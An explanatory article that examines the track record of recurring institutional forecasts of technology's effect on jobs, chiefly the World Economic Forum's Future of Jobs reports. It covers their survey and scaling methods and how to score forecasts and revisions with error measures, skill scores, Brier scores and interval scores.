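# The track record of recurring institutional forecasts of technology's effect on jobs, and how to score it

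## What are these reports, and what do they forecast?

Several large institutions regularly publish figures on how technology will change employment. The best known come from the World Economic Forum, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the OECD and the McKinsey Global Institute. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs business surveys that now include questions about AI and staffing. Governments use such figures to plan training, careers advisers use them to counsel students, and journalists use them in articles about robots. Some of the older forecasts have reached their target dates, so readers can compare them with what happened. To do that, they need to know what the institutions originally claimed, which was quite often less than people remember.

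### The publishers

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss foundation best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. It set up its Future of Jobs Survey in 2015 and has published five reports from it, in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025. For each report, it asks executives at large companies, mostly heads of personnel and strategy, how they expect jobs to change over the next four or five years. Its staff then scale the answers up to millions of jobs. In her preface to *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), managing director Saadia Zahidi addresses workers, businesses, governments, educators and civil society. In late November 2026, the 2025 edition was still the newest one listed in the World Economic Forum's *Our insights and tools*.

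The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a statistical agency within the US Department of Labor, has advised Americans on the outlook for occupations since the 1940s. It publishes ten-year projections for the whole economy and for more than 800 occupations. It updated them every two years for decades and now does so every year. The latest set, *Employment Projections* (2026), came out in August and covers 2025 to 2035. Students, jobseekers and careers counsellors use the projections to see which jobs are in demand. State agencies base local projections on them, and policymakers use both the national and local projections to decide where to spend money on education and training, so mistakes in the figures can affect people fairly directly.

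Since 2016 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation. It publishes these estimates in working papers and its yearly *Employment Outlook*, not in a single report, mainly for labour and education ministries. The estimates usually include no date by which the jobs would disappear. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, has estimated since 2017 how much of people's working time technology could take over. It has revised its estimates at irregular intervals, often looking ahead to 2030, for executives and officials.

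The New York Fed works on a much smaller scale, surveying manufacturers and service firms in and around New York State each month. Since 2024 it has occasionally asked them whether they have hired, retrained or laid off workers because of AI, and whether they expect to in the next six months. These forecasts can be checked soon after they are made because they cover such a short period.

### Forecasts, projections, exposure estimates and scenarios

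A forecast states what its author expects to happen by a given date. The World Economic Forum's press release *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) forecasts in its title that machines will do more than half of workplace tasks by 2025, up from the 29% that employers estimated for 2018. The forecast has a quantity, a date and no conditions, so a reader in 2026 can mark it right or wrong.

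A projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held. The Bureau projects that US employment will grow 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, and its technical note describes the figures as "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". The Bureau first projects the labour force. It then assumes full employment in 2035, which makes the number of jobs roughly equal to the number of workers, less the few who are between jobs. It also assumes that technology and productivity advance at about their historical pace. The total therefore cannot show mass unemployment, whatever AI's effect on jobs, and the extra 5.9 million jobs reflect these assumptions rather than a finding about AI. The Bureau's views about technology do affect the projected mix of occupations. For example, it projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs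 over the decade, partly because of automation tools.

An exposure estimate measures how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist, but doesn't predict what will happen to employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released one, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, alongside its August 2026 projections. The Bureau's staff ranked 831 occupations on five measures from outside the Bureau, then sorted them into four groups, from low to very high. Three of the measures compare what AI can do with the work an occupation involves, and two draw on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and the Bureau warns that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline". The best-known OECD and McKinsey numbers are mostly exposure estimates too, although McKinsey also publishes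 scenarios, with dates, for how fast firms might adopt the technology.

A scenario describes one possible future, usually alongside others that contradict it. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI progress and workforce readiness to produce four scenarios for 2030. The Embedding Project lists them as Supercharged Progress, The Age of Displacement, Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress. The Forum calls all four plausible. One of them will probably look about right by 2030, so a set of scenarios cannot build up a track record the way a forecast can.

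The World Economic Forum's job totals are harder to classify because the wording changes between reports. In *The Future of Jobs* (2016), the Forum writes that "current trends could lead to" a net loss of 5.1 million jobs, which is close to a projection. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, it presents its totals as "one set of estimates" and asks readers to treat them with caution. It still seems fair to judge the totals as forecasts, because they rest on what employers expect, they carry a date, and the Forum lists no assumptions whose failure would excuse a miss.

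Caveats like these are seldom repeated, and within days the 2016 figure was being reported without its own. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), announced changes "leading to" a net loss of over 5 million jobs. The Forum's blog post, *5 million jobs to be lost by 2020* (2016), said the jobs "will be lost". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also wrote "will", and its headline, *Robots to make 5m jobless by 2020*, attributed the losses to robots. But in the Forum's survey, far more employers named flexible work and the changing nature of work as a top driver of change (44%) than robotics and autonomous transport (9%) or artificial intelligence (7%).

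News outlets also sometimes treat exposure estimates as predictions. The Bureau had flagged 18 occupations as exposed to AI, and Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) described them as jobs "expected to be impacted". Several had shrunk a good deal. Employment in the whole group, about 10 million jobs, had fallen by 0.2% in a year in which total employment rose by 0.8%. That gap may mean something, but "heavy job losses" is a strong phrase for it, and the Bureau's list was never a prediction. TechInformed, by contrast, told its readers that the Bureau's new ranking does not show which jobs will disappear.

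The change is subtler with scenarios. The Tribune's agency story *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper* opens by saying that AI "is set to profoundly reshape" labour markets, and only then mentions the four scenarios. That opening seems inconsistent with one of them, Stalled Progress. Summaries can misstate even plain forecasts. In *Future of Jobs Report shows 78 million new jobs globally*, the CDI, Britain's professional body for careers advisers, described the new jobs that the Forum expected by 2030 as jobs already created "in the year".

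### Jobs lost, jobs gained and tasks

Displacement is the number of jobs a given change eliminates, not counting any it creates. Net change is jobs created minus jobs lost over a period, so it can be positive even when displacement is high. In the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum expects 92 million jobs to disappear by 2030 and 170 million to be created, a net gain of 78 million. A net gain may not help the people who lost their jobs, because the new jobs may go to others, as when clerks are laid off and nurses are hired.

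A writer can make the same report sound grim or cheerful by choosing between these numbers. The Recycler's *COVID and automation to claim 85 million jobs* (2020) gave only displacement in its headline, although the Forum expected 97 million new jobs over the same years. The press release for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) is more cheerful, leading with the net figure, which it calls 78 million "new job opportunities".

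Jobs and tasks are also easy to confuse. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over some of them while the person stays. Employers surveyed in 2020 put the machines' share of tasks at about a third and expected it to reach 47% by 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). Yet in the Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), they expected, on average, to fully displace only 6% of their workers. A share of tasks also doesn't measure the total amount of work. As the Forum notes in its 2025 edition, people could do a smaller share of a larger output and be as busy as before. That edition also replaced the earlier split between humans and machines with three categories, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the old ones. Employers in 2025 put 47% of tasks with humans alone, 22% mainly with technology and 30% with a combination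 of both, and they expected roughly equal thirds by 2030.

### The Forum's headline figures

The table gives the Forum's job totals in millions. The last column divides the net change by the number of jobs covered, where the Forum supplies that number.

| Edition | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change | Target year | Population covered | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 | 2020 | 15 economies and regional blocs with 65% of the world's workforce | no base given |
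| 2018 | 75 | 133 | +58 | 2022 | Large employers outside farming, 20 economies | no base given |
| 2020 | 85 | 97 | +12 | 2025 | Medium and large businesses, 15 industries, 26 economies | no base given |
| 2023 | 83 | 69 | −14 | 2027 | 673 million jobs; survey in 45 economies | −2% |
| 2025 | 92 | 170 | +78 | 2030 | 1.18 billion employees; survey in 55 economies | +7% |

(The 2016 press release has 2.1 million new jobs where the report has 2 million. The net figure of 5.1 million fits the report.)

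For 2018, net change can be calculated as a share of jobs only for the companies that answered the survey. They employed just over 15 million people and expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million, a net gain of about 5%. In the 2020 edition, employers expected declining roles to shrink from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. These percentages don't show the net change in jobs, because the total workforce may also grow or shrink.

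The 7% net gain for 2025 is a share of the 1.18 billion employees in roles for which the survey had enough answers, though the Forum calls it a share of "today's total employment". According to the Forum's appendix, the world has about 2.76 billion employees, including China, and the survey excluded small firms and informal work. If the roles left out neither grew nor shrank, the net gain would be closer to 3%.

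The net figures can't be compared across editions to show whether the outlook for jobs improved or worsened, because the editions measure different things. The population covered changes every time, ranging from 15 economies to 55. The 2018 edition left out farming, and the 2020 edition added smaller companies. Some editions forecast four years ahead and others five. The causes differ too. The 2018 and 2020 displacement figures refer to a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines, while the other editions count every large trend, including ageing populations, the green transition and slow growth. Of the 78 million net new jobs in the 2025 edition, employers attribute only about 2 million to AI and information processing, which they expect to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million.

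The Forum has still read the column as a series. When the 2020 edition came out, Zahidi told reporters that "the rate of job destruction has gone up", and the NZ Herald compared the new figure of 85 million with the 75 million of two years before. But 75 million jobs over the four years from 2018 to 2022 is nearly 19 million a year, and 85 million over five years is 17 million a year, so on that count the rate had fallen. The Forum's 2018 press release refers to "five years", which would make the earlier rate 15 million a year and mean that the rate had risen. The figures are weak evidence of a trend, because its direction depends on whether 2018 counts as a whole year and because the 2020 edition covered six more economies.

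The swing from minus 14 million in 2023 to plus 78 million in 2025 looks too big to explain this way. Much of it comes from farmworkers, who account for 35 million additional jobs in the 2025 edition, nearly half the net gain. The Forum attributes their growth mainly to the green transition. The 2023 edition forecast about 3 million additional jobs for agricultural professionals.

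## How does a survey of employers become a global job figure?

The World Economic Forum turns executives' answers into job totals in roughly the same way each time. It averages the percentage growth or decline they expect in each kind of job, then multiplies that by the number of people worldwide who do the job. But the Forum has changed the details between editions, and some of the changes could move the total by tens of millions of jobs.

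### Who answers

For the 2016 edition, the World Economic Forum drew up a list of 2,450 companies. It took the world's 100 largest employers in each industry, added the 50 largest in each country it wanted to cover, and picked some fast-growing smaller firms from its own network. About 15% of the list, 371 companies with 13.5 million employees in total, filled in the online questionnaire in the first half of 2015. Nearly half of the respondents ran human resources for their whole company, and a third sat on the board or in top management. The rest were mostly strategy officers, country directors and personnel managers.

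These companies supplied 1,346 answers about particular occupations in particular places. One company could supply several, so the answers are not fully independent. The Forum reported results for a country only if it had at least 30 answers about that country, which is not many for a country the size of India. It dropped six countries that fell short, including Russia, South Korea and Nigeria.

From 2018 the World Economic Forum relied more on regional partners to pass its questionnaire to leading companies. It asked them to include firms among their country's top 100 employers, and 313 companies answered the 2018 survey. The Forum doesn't report how many companies it approached for the 2018, 2023 or 2025 editions, so readers can't calculate a response rate. *The labour market is harnessing the power of technology*, an article in the magazine of the Russian petrochemicals company SIBUR,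 puts the 2020 sample at nearly 300 companies.

| Edition | Companies | Their employees | Size of company sought | What respondents estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 13.5 million | Largest employers, plus some fast-growing smaller firms | Growth or decline of occupations |
| 2018 | 313 | 15.1 million | Leading companies, no minimum | Share of staff in growing, stable and declining roles, now and in 2022 |
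| 2020 | Nearly 300 | 8 million | Medium and large | Share of staff in emerging and declining roles, now and in 2025 |
| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 100 employees or more | Share of staff in six groups of roles, now and in 2027 |
| 2025 | 1,043 | 14.1 million | 500 employees or more | Current share of staff in four groups of roles, and the growth or decline of three of them |

The number of companies surveyed has more than tripled since 2018, but together they employ slightly fewer people. The average company surveyed had about 48,000 employees in 2018 and 13,500 in 2025. Some of the difference between editions may therefore come from a change in which companies answered rather than a change in what they expect.

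### What the Forum asks them

In 2016, the World Economic Forum asked personnel chiefs "to imagine how jobs in their industry will change" by 2020. It also asked about occupations within their own companies, so the answers may mix two kinds of forecast. Adding up the forecasts of forty bank executives makes sense if each predicts the staff of her own bank, but not if each predicts employment in banking as a whole, because then they are all estimating the same number. Executives know much more about their own hiring plans than about their competitors'.

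Later editions improve on this by concentrating on the company's own workforce, but most ask about shares of that workforce. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), respondents sorted occupations into six groups, based on whether the role employs many people or is small and specialised, and whether it is growing, stable or declining. They named up to three occupations per group and estimated what share of the workforce each group made up in 2023 and would make up in 2027.

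As with the 2020 percentages, shares like these can't show whether a company expects to grow. A company that plans to double its staff and one that plans to halve it can give identical answers. Shares can also show a decline where nobody loses a job. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 100 clerks, and expects to grow to 1,250 employees while keeping all 100 clerks. Clerks would fall from 10% to 8% of the workforce. If the respondent has put clerks in a declining group, the Forum's formula records a 20% fall.

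The net loss of 14 million jobs in the 2023 edition seems to come from employers expecting common occupations to make up a smaller share of their staff and rarer ones a larger share; it doesn't mean that they expected to shrink. Data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks made up over half of the expected job losses, and there are far more of them in the world than machine learning specialists.

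For 2025, the World Economic Forum asked for each group's current share and then for its expected growth or decline, so companies could now report that they expected to grow overall. But the Forum also cut the six groups to four: growing main roles, declining main roles, stable main roles, and small but strategically important roles that are growing. There is no group for small roles that are shrinking, which probably tilts the results upwards, though it's hard to tell by how much. Some of the swing from minus 14 million to plus 78 million between the two surveys may therefore come from the change in questions rather than a change in the outlook for jobs.

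### How the Forum averages the answers

The 2016 edition combined occupations into broader job families, such as office work or sales. The World Economic Forum gave more weight to occupations that respondents mentioned more often, on the "simplifying assumption" that these employ more people. That may often be true, but executives also mention a job because it is new or hard to fill.

In 2023 the World Economic Forum calculated a rate of job change for each occupation, giving every company the same weight whatever its size. For example, clerks might make up 10% of the staff at two companies, one with 200 employees and one with 200,000. The small company expects that share to fall to 7%, and the large one expects no change. The Forum's formula adds the changes in share (−3 and 0) and divides by the sum of the current shares (10 and 10), giving a fall of 15%. If there were 40 million clerks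 worldwide, that would mean a loss of 6 million jobs. If the formula used the number of clerks instead, the small company would go from 20 to 14 and the large one would stay at 20,000. The combined fall would be 0.03%, or about 12,000 jobs worldwide.

The 2025 edition also averages responses with equal weight for each respondent. This is defensible if each executive is giving an informed opinion about the future of clerks in general, but it makes less sense if the result is meant to total companies' plans, which is how most readers would understand a figure in millions of jobs.

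### From percentages to millions

For its 2016 report, the World Economic Forum multiplied each job family's growth rate by the number of people working in it across the countries covered. It left out China's 770 million workers because it had no comparable data for them. Only 12 of the 19 job families, which employed about 516 million people, have an estimate. The total therefore includes no gains or losses from the other seven, which include farming, transport, healthcare and hospitality.

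This step seems to contain a mistake. The Forum gives a growth rate of −4.91% for office and administrative work, which employed 96.9 million people. Multiplying the two gives 4.76 million jobs lost, which is the figure the Forum published for all of 2015 to 2020. But its appendix describes such rates as compound annual growth rates, and a decline of 4.91% a year would eliminate about 21.6 million office jobs over five years. The published figures for the other job families also equal a single year of change at the stated rate.

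Compounding all 12 rates over five years gives about 33 million jobs lost and 10 million created, a net loss of roughly 23 million instead of 5.1 million. Either the rates are five-year totals and the Forum described them wrongly, or the "five million jobs" figure covers only one of the five years. The appendix fits the second reading better but doesn't prove it.

In 2018 the World Economic Forum instead multiplied the surveyed companies' figures by about 76, turning 0.98 million lost jobs into 75 million and 1.74 million new jobs into 133 million. Multiplying the companies' 15.1 million employees by the same factor gives about 1.16 billion, which must be close to the Forum's estimate of how many people worked for large companies outside farming. The Forum based that estimate on employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and adjusted them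 using data from the World Bank and the US and EU statistical agencies on how many people work for large firms.

With a multiplier this big, every 13,000 jobs in the survey become a million in the headline figure. One percentage point of the surveyed workforce is about 151,000 jobs, or 11.6 million after scaling up. If the companies had expected to lose one point more and gain one point less, the forecast net gain would have fallen from 58 million to 35 million.

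The same report contains a larger discrepancy. The Forum writes that declining roles will fall from 31% to 21% of the surveyed workforce, and emerging roles will rise from 16% to 27%. In a workforce of 15.1 million, a fall of 10 percentage points is 1.5 million jobs lost, but the report gives 0.98 million. A rise of 11 points is about 1.7 million jobs gained. Scaling these up in the same way gives 116 million jobs lost and 127 million created, for a net gain of about 12 million instead of 58 million. The Forum's note on its method doesn't explain the difference. Growth in the total workforce might account for some of it, because the Forum applied the shares to ILO employment figures for both 2018 and 2022.

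In the 2020 figures, declining roles lose 6.4 points of workforce share and emerging roles gain only 5.7, yet the World Economic Forum expected 12 million more jobs to appear than to disappear. These figures are consistent if the workforce grows by about 7%, from 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion. Without that growth, the shares employers reported would give a net loss of about 10 million. If the Forum assumed this growth, the net gain in its 2020 headline came from that assumption.

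For 2023, the World Economic Forum multiplied each occupation's rate by the ILO's count of employees in it. The ILO's categories are broader than the Forum's, so the Forum sometimes split one category among several jobs according to how often respondents had picked each job. The ILO data had no usable figures for China, India or Indonesia, and the final estimate covered 673 million employees. Extending it to more workers, the Forum wrote, "would require unfounded assumptions regarding the structure of labour markets".

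Two years later the World Economic Forum made such an assumption, that China's mix of occupations matches the global pattern, and used it to raise its count of the world's employees from 2.18 billion to 2.76 billion. If the adjustment applied evenly, it accounts for about 16 million jobs, or a fifth of the net gain of 78 million. A change of one percentage point in the average answer changes the headline figure by 11.8 million jobs, because the 2025 base is 1.18 billion employees.

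### Companies that don't answer or don't exist yet

In 2016, 85% of the companies on the list didn't reply. With a random sample, statisticians can calculate the likely error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The Forum's respondents chose to take part, so increasing their number from 371 companies to 1,043 doesn't guarantee a more accurate result.

Companies with a detailed staffing plan may be more willing to answer, and those about to lay people off may be less willing, which could make the results too optimistic. But companies in the middle of a big technology project may also be more willing to respond, and they may expect more upheaval than most. The 2016 questionnaire required the company's name and the respondent's contact details, although the World Economic Forum promised to keep individual answers confidential. The Forum suggested that the sensitivity of the topic and worries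 about confidentiality had reduced the number of responses in some countries.

Because the survey leaves out small firms, the Forum tried in 2018 to limit its totals to people who work for large companies. The 2023 and 2025 editions multiply the survey's percentages by all employees in an occupation, so they apply the expectations of companies with at least 500 staff even to a bookkeeper at a family firm. This is probably most doubtful for farm work. The 2025 edition's figure of 35 million extra farmworkers is based on what large organisations expect, though many farmworkers presumably work on much smaller farms.

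A company founded in 2027 can't answer a survey in 2024, so the survey will tend to underestimate job creation. In 2016 the World Economic Forum said it had included some medium-sized, fast-growing companies because researchers generally consider them the largest source of net new jobs. Few executives will forecast their own company's collapse, so surveys will also tend to underestimate job losses, which pushes the net figure in the opposite direction. The Forum's method doesn't estimate either error.

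### Jobs that move between companies

When a bank closes its call centre and hires a contractor to take the calls, the bank loses jobs and the contractor gains them, but the total number of people answering telephones may not change. If both companies are in the survey, the move adds to both displacement and job creation, and the net change is correct. If the contractor is too small for the survey, the Forum counts only the loss and then scales it up.

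Employers' estimates of declining roles probably often combine jobs lost to automation with jobs moved to other firms. In the World Economic Forum's 2018 survey, 48% of companies expected to use more contractors for specialised tasks by 2022, 59% expected to change which parts of their production they did themselves and which they bought in, and half expected automation to reduce their current workforce. An executive might well report all three, and her estimate of declining roles wouldn't show how many jobs were lost to each change.

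Competition causes an error in the other direction. Several supermarket chains may each plan to hire because each expects to win customers from the others, and they can't all be right. A chain may also grow by driving small shops out of business, in which case the survey would count its new cashiers but not the shopkeepers' lost jobs. Official statistics on whole economies avoid most of these problems because they cover both large and small employers, but they can only count jobs after the changes have happened.

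### One number or several

A respondent who expects 10% fewer clerks may be almost certain of it, or may think that anything from no change to a 30% cut is possible. The World Economic Forum collects only the single figure, not how sure the respondent is. It also doesn't publish a range around its totals to show how much respondents disagreed. Its 2018 report mentioned "a range of estimates" but printed only one set. In 2016 the Forum hoped its trend data would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong", and in 2023 it called its net figure of minus 14 million highly uncertain. Readers still can't tell whether that means somewhere between minus 20 and minus 8 million, or whether zero and plus 50 million were also reasonable possibilities.

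Other surveys measure employers' uncertainty directly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty with economists from Stanford and the University of Chicago. Executives at US companies give five possible figures, from lowest to highest, for how many people their own company will employ in a year's time. They then give each figure a probability, with the five adding up to 100%.

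Suppose a company with 1,000 employees gives five possible future headcounts of 900, 960, 1,000, 1,030 and 1,080, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying each figure by its probability and adding the results gives an expected headcount of 996, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 46 people. The company expects almost no change but wouldn't be surprised to end up 5% larger or smaller. In a Forum-style survey, it might have reported only a stable workforce.

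Asking about total headcount also avoids the problem with shares, since an executive who expects her company to grow will give larger numbers. Because the question is about her own company one year ahead, researchers can later compare her answer with the payroll. The Atlanta Fed's survey can't replace the Forum's, because it covers one country and looks only a year ahead. Like the Forum's survey, it also misses companies that don't exist yet. But the Forum could ask its own respondents the same kind of question about a date five years away. It could then publish a range with its headline figure, and readers could check at the target date whether the outcome fell inside it.

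## How should a forecast and its later revisions be scored?

To score a forecast, readers need the outcome and a benchmark, because an error that would be poor for a forecast of next year's population might be good for one of the price of oil. When an institution publishes repeated forecasts, readers can also check whether it revised its figures soon enough. The World Economic Forum's surveys allow both checks for the share of work done by machines. In 2018, the Forum reported that employers put this share at 29% of the hours spent on work tasks and expected it to reach 42% by 2022. In its 2023 edition, the Forum put the share at 34%.

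### One forecast and one outcome

The error is the forecast minus the outcome, here 42 − 34 = 8 percentage points. A positive error means that employers expected too much automation. The absolute error drops the sign so that errors of +8 and −8 don't cancel out when averaged. Some scorers square the errors instead, so that one miss of 8 points counts as much as four misses of 4 points. A forecaster minimizes her expected absolute error by reporting the median of her probability distribution, and her expected squared error by reporting the mean. The two can differ a lot for a technology that will probably spread slowly but might spread quickly.

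Bias is the average signed error over many forecasts. It shows whether a forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low, but someone who is 20 points too high one year and 20 points too low the next has no bias, and their forecasts aren't much use. With a single forecast, bias equals the error, so an error of +8 doesn't show that the forecaster tends to forecast too high.

In the 2020 edition, the second case, employers put the machines' share at 33% and expected it to reach 47% by 2025. A straight line between those two figures passes through 41.4% in 2023, which is 7.4 points above the 34% that employers reported that year. The two forecasts were therefore too high by an average of 7.7 points. This looks more like a consistent tendency to overestimate, but both errors depend on the same figure of 34%, and the same media coverage of robots may have influenced employers in both 2018 and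 2020.

Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster correctly predicted growth or decline. Employers have a perfect record on this measure because they expected the machines' share to rise and it did, but anyone who always predicts more automation would have the same record. The measure also gives a forecast of 30% the same credit as a forecast of 90%. It is more informative for a long list of occupations, some of which grow while others shrink, but the scorer should still compare the result with a simple guess. If 80% of occupations grew, predicting growth for all of them would be right 80% of the time.

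The skill score makes this kind of comparison for the size of the error:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the naive baseline)

The simplest naive baseline is "no change". In 2018 it would have predicted that machines would still do 29% of the work in 2022, an error of 5 points. The employers' forecast was off by 8 points, so its skill score is 1 − 8/5, or −0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1 and one that matches the baseline scores 0, so employers would have done better by answering that nothing would change. With squared errors the score is 1 − 64/25, or about −1.6. The forecast is still worse than the baseline, but because the score depends on the kind of error used, anyone who quotes it needs to say which kind that is.

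Skill scores can mislead when the baseline happens to be nearly perfect. For the 2020 forecast, "no change" would have predicted 33% in 2023 and missed by one point, so the skill score is 1 − 7.4/1, or −6.4. That is about ten times worse than the 2018 forecast's score, even though the 2020 forecast was slightly closer. Averaging the two skill scores gives −3.5, mostly because the 2020 baseline happened to be so accurate. Adding up the errors before dividing is safer. The two forecasts missed by 15.4 points in total and the two baselines by 6, for a combined skill score of about −1.6.

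The choice of baseline matters as much. Another common baseline is a continuation of the past trend. The machines' share rose from 29% to 33% between the 2018 and 2020 editions, or 2 points a year, which would have put it at 39% in 2023. Against that baseline, which missed by 5 points, the 2020 forecast scores about −0.5 instead of −6.4. The 2018 forecast can't be scored against a trend because the Forum had no earlier figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also uses a naive baseline when it evaluates its own projections. A scorer who picks the baseline after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look better or worse.

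### What counts as the outcome

All of these scores rely on 34% being correct, but it is an estimate too. Most of the companies that the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2023 were presumably not among those that had answered in 2018, so a one-point change between editions, such as the rise from 33% to 34%, could easily come from a change in the sample. The question is also hard to answer precisely. If an accountant types figures into a spreadsheet and the spreadsheet adds them up, two sensible executives could disagree about whether a person or a machine did the task.

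The figures also cover different sets of tasks. The 2018 forecast for 2025 was about tasks that already existed in 2018. Saadia Zahidi of the World Economic Forum referred to "the majority of workplace tasks in existence today" in a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018). The Forum similarly wrote in 2020 that its forecast was "based on today's tasks". But employers in 2023 presumably described the work they had that year, including tasks that hadn't existed five years earlier.

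If people do most of the new tasks, this mismatch makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Suppose a company had 100 hours of work in 2018, and machines took over 42 of those hours by 2022, as employers expected. If the staff also took on 24 hours of new work, machines would be doing 42 hours out of 124, or 34%. The forecast would have been right, but the later survey would still have shown the same 34%. That would take a lot of new work in about four years, all of it done by people, so the mismatch probably explains only part of the miss. The Forum compares the figures without adjusting for it.

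The timing slightly favours the forecasters. The Forum published the 34% figure at the end of April 2023, so automation may have had a few extra months to reach the level forecast for 2022.

### Forecasts with probabilities

An error of 8 points would be a bad miss for someone who was nearly certain of 42%, and an ordinary one for someone who thought anything from 25% to 60% was possible. A scorer can tell these forecasters apart only if they gave probabilities.

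Suppose a forecaster said in 2018 that there was a 70% chance machines would do more than half of tasks by 2025. The usual way to score this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if machines do more than half of tasks by 2025 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

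The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes 70% and answers 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she answers 100% to sound decisive, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero when p equals q.

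Squaring the gap between probability and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the scorer used the plain gap, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for answering 70%, and 0.30 for answering 100%. Because lower scores are better, the forecaster would do best by exaggerating.

Probabilities also let a scorer test calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events that she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The same idea applies to ranges. If employers had given a range of 32% to 52% for 2022 and said they were 80% sure of it, the outcome of 34% would have fallen inside. A range of 39% to 45% would have missed. One miss proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster should miss with a fifth of her 80% ranges. Over 20 ranges she would expect about four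 misses, and ten would be very hard to blame on bad luck. (That assumes that the ranges are for separate events. Twenty occupations in the same edition may all miss together because of one recession.)

A forecaster could get a good calibration record by giving very wide ranges, so the score should penalise width as well. The standard interval score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 34%, the range from 32% to 52% scores 20. The range from 39% to 45% is only 6 points wide but misses by 5, so it scores 6 + 50 = 56. A forecaster who could correctly narrow the range to 31% to 37% would score 6.

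Like the Forum's job totals, the 42% forecast has neither a probability nor a range. Readers can measure its error but can't test its calibration, and more editions won't help as long as each one gives only single figures. Readers can at most estimate a typical error from past forecasts and apply it to the newest one, but the task-share series has very few past forecasts so far.

### Revisions and rolling windows

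Suppose a weather service forecasts on Monday that Saturday will be 20 degrees. If it changes that to 17 on Tuesday, it has revised its forecast, because both figures are for Saturday. A Tuesday forecast of 17 degrees for Sunday would not by itself show a revision, because the service may still expect 20 degrees on Saturday.

The World Economic Forum's headline figures are mostly forecasts for new periods rather than revisions of earlier forecasts. In 2018 the Forum announced that this and future editions would aim for "a (rolling) five-year outlook". No two editions give job totals for the same year, so the difference between one total and the next reflects a change of period as well as any change of opinion or method. The Bureau's main projections also roll forward.

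A rolling window can make a forecast look steady when its target date keeps slipping. In 2018 employers expected machines to do 42% of the work by 2022. In 2023 they expected 42% again, but by 2027. Someone who compared only the percentages would see no change, though the target date was now five years later.

The task share is unusual because the 2018, 2020 and 2023 editions all allow an estimate for the same year, 2025. The 2020 edition includes a forecast for that year. In 2018, the World Economic Forum wrote only that machines would perform "more than half" of current tasks by 2025, but extending the pace it expected up to 2022 for another three years gives about 52%. For the 2023 edition, the estimate is 38%, because 2025 is halfway between the year for which employers reported 34% and 2027, for which they expected 42%.

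| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast | Expected rise per year | Implied share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% in 2022 | 3.25 points | about 52% |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% in 2025 | 2.8 points | 47% |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% in 2027 | 2 points | about 38% |

From 2018 to 2023, the share rose by about 1 point a year. Employers lowered the pace they expected each time, but even in 2023 they expected the share to rise about twice as fast as it had.

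The straight lines are an assumption, since companies may adopt technology slowly at first and quickly later. But the direction of the revisions doesn't depend on it. As long as the 2023 respondents didn't expect the share to fall at any point, they must have expected between 34% and 42% in 2025, which is 5 to 13 points below the 47% in the 2020 edition. That 47% is also below the Forum's 2018 forecast of "more than half", whatever exact figure the Forum had in mind.

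The Forum didn't present the first of these changes as a revision. In 2020 it wrote that a central finding from 2018 "continues to hold", because people and machines would be "at parity" by 2025. But the headline of its 2018 press release claimed that machines would do most of the work. The 2020 forecast put their share at 47%, which leaves most of the work to people, so a change of only about 5 points reversed that claim.

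In 2023 the Forum was much more open. It wrote that the share of automated tasks had "increased less than previously expected", that the rise since 2020 was negligible, and that this contradicted employers' forecasts. It also noted that the 2020 edition had come out during lockdowns and remote working, when expectations for automation were high. The Forum deserves credit for putting this in the report's summary, which few institutions do. But it made the revision look smaller than it was. It wrote that employers had lowered their predictions by 5%, from 47% by 2025 to 42% by 2027, which allows two more years for the lower figure. For 2025 alone, the cut was about 9 points. The Forum also went back only to 2020 in that passage, so it didn't mention that employers in 2018 had expected 42% by 2022.

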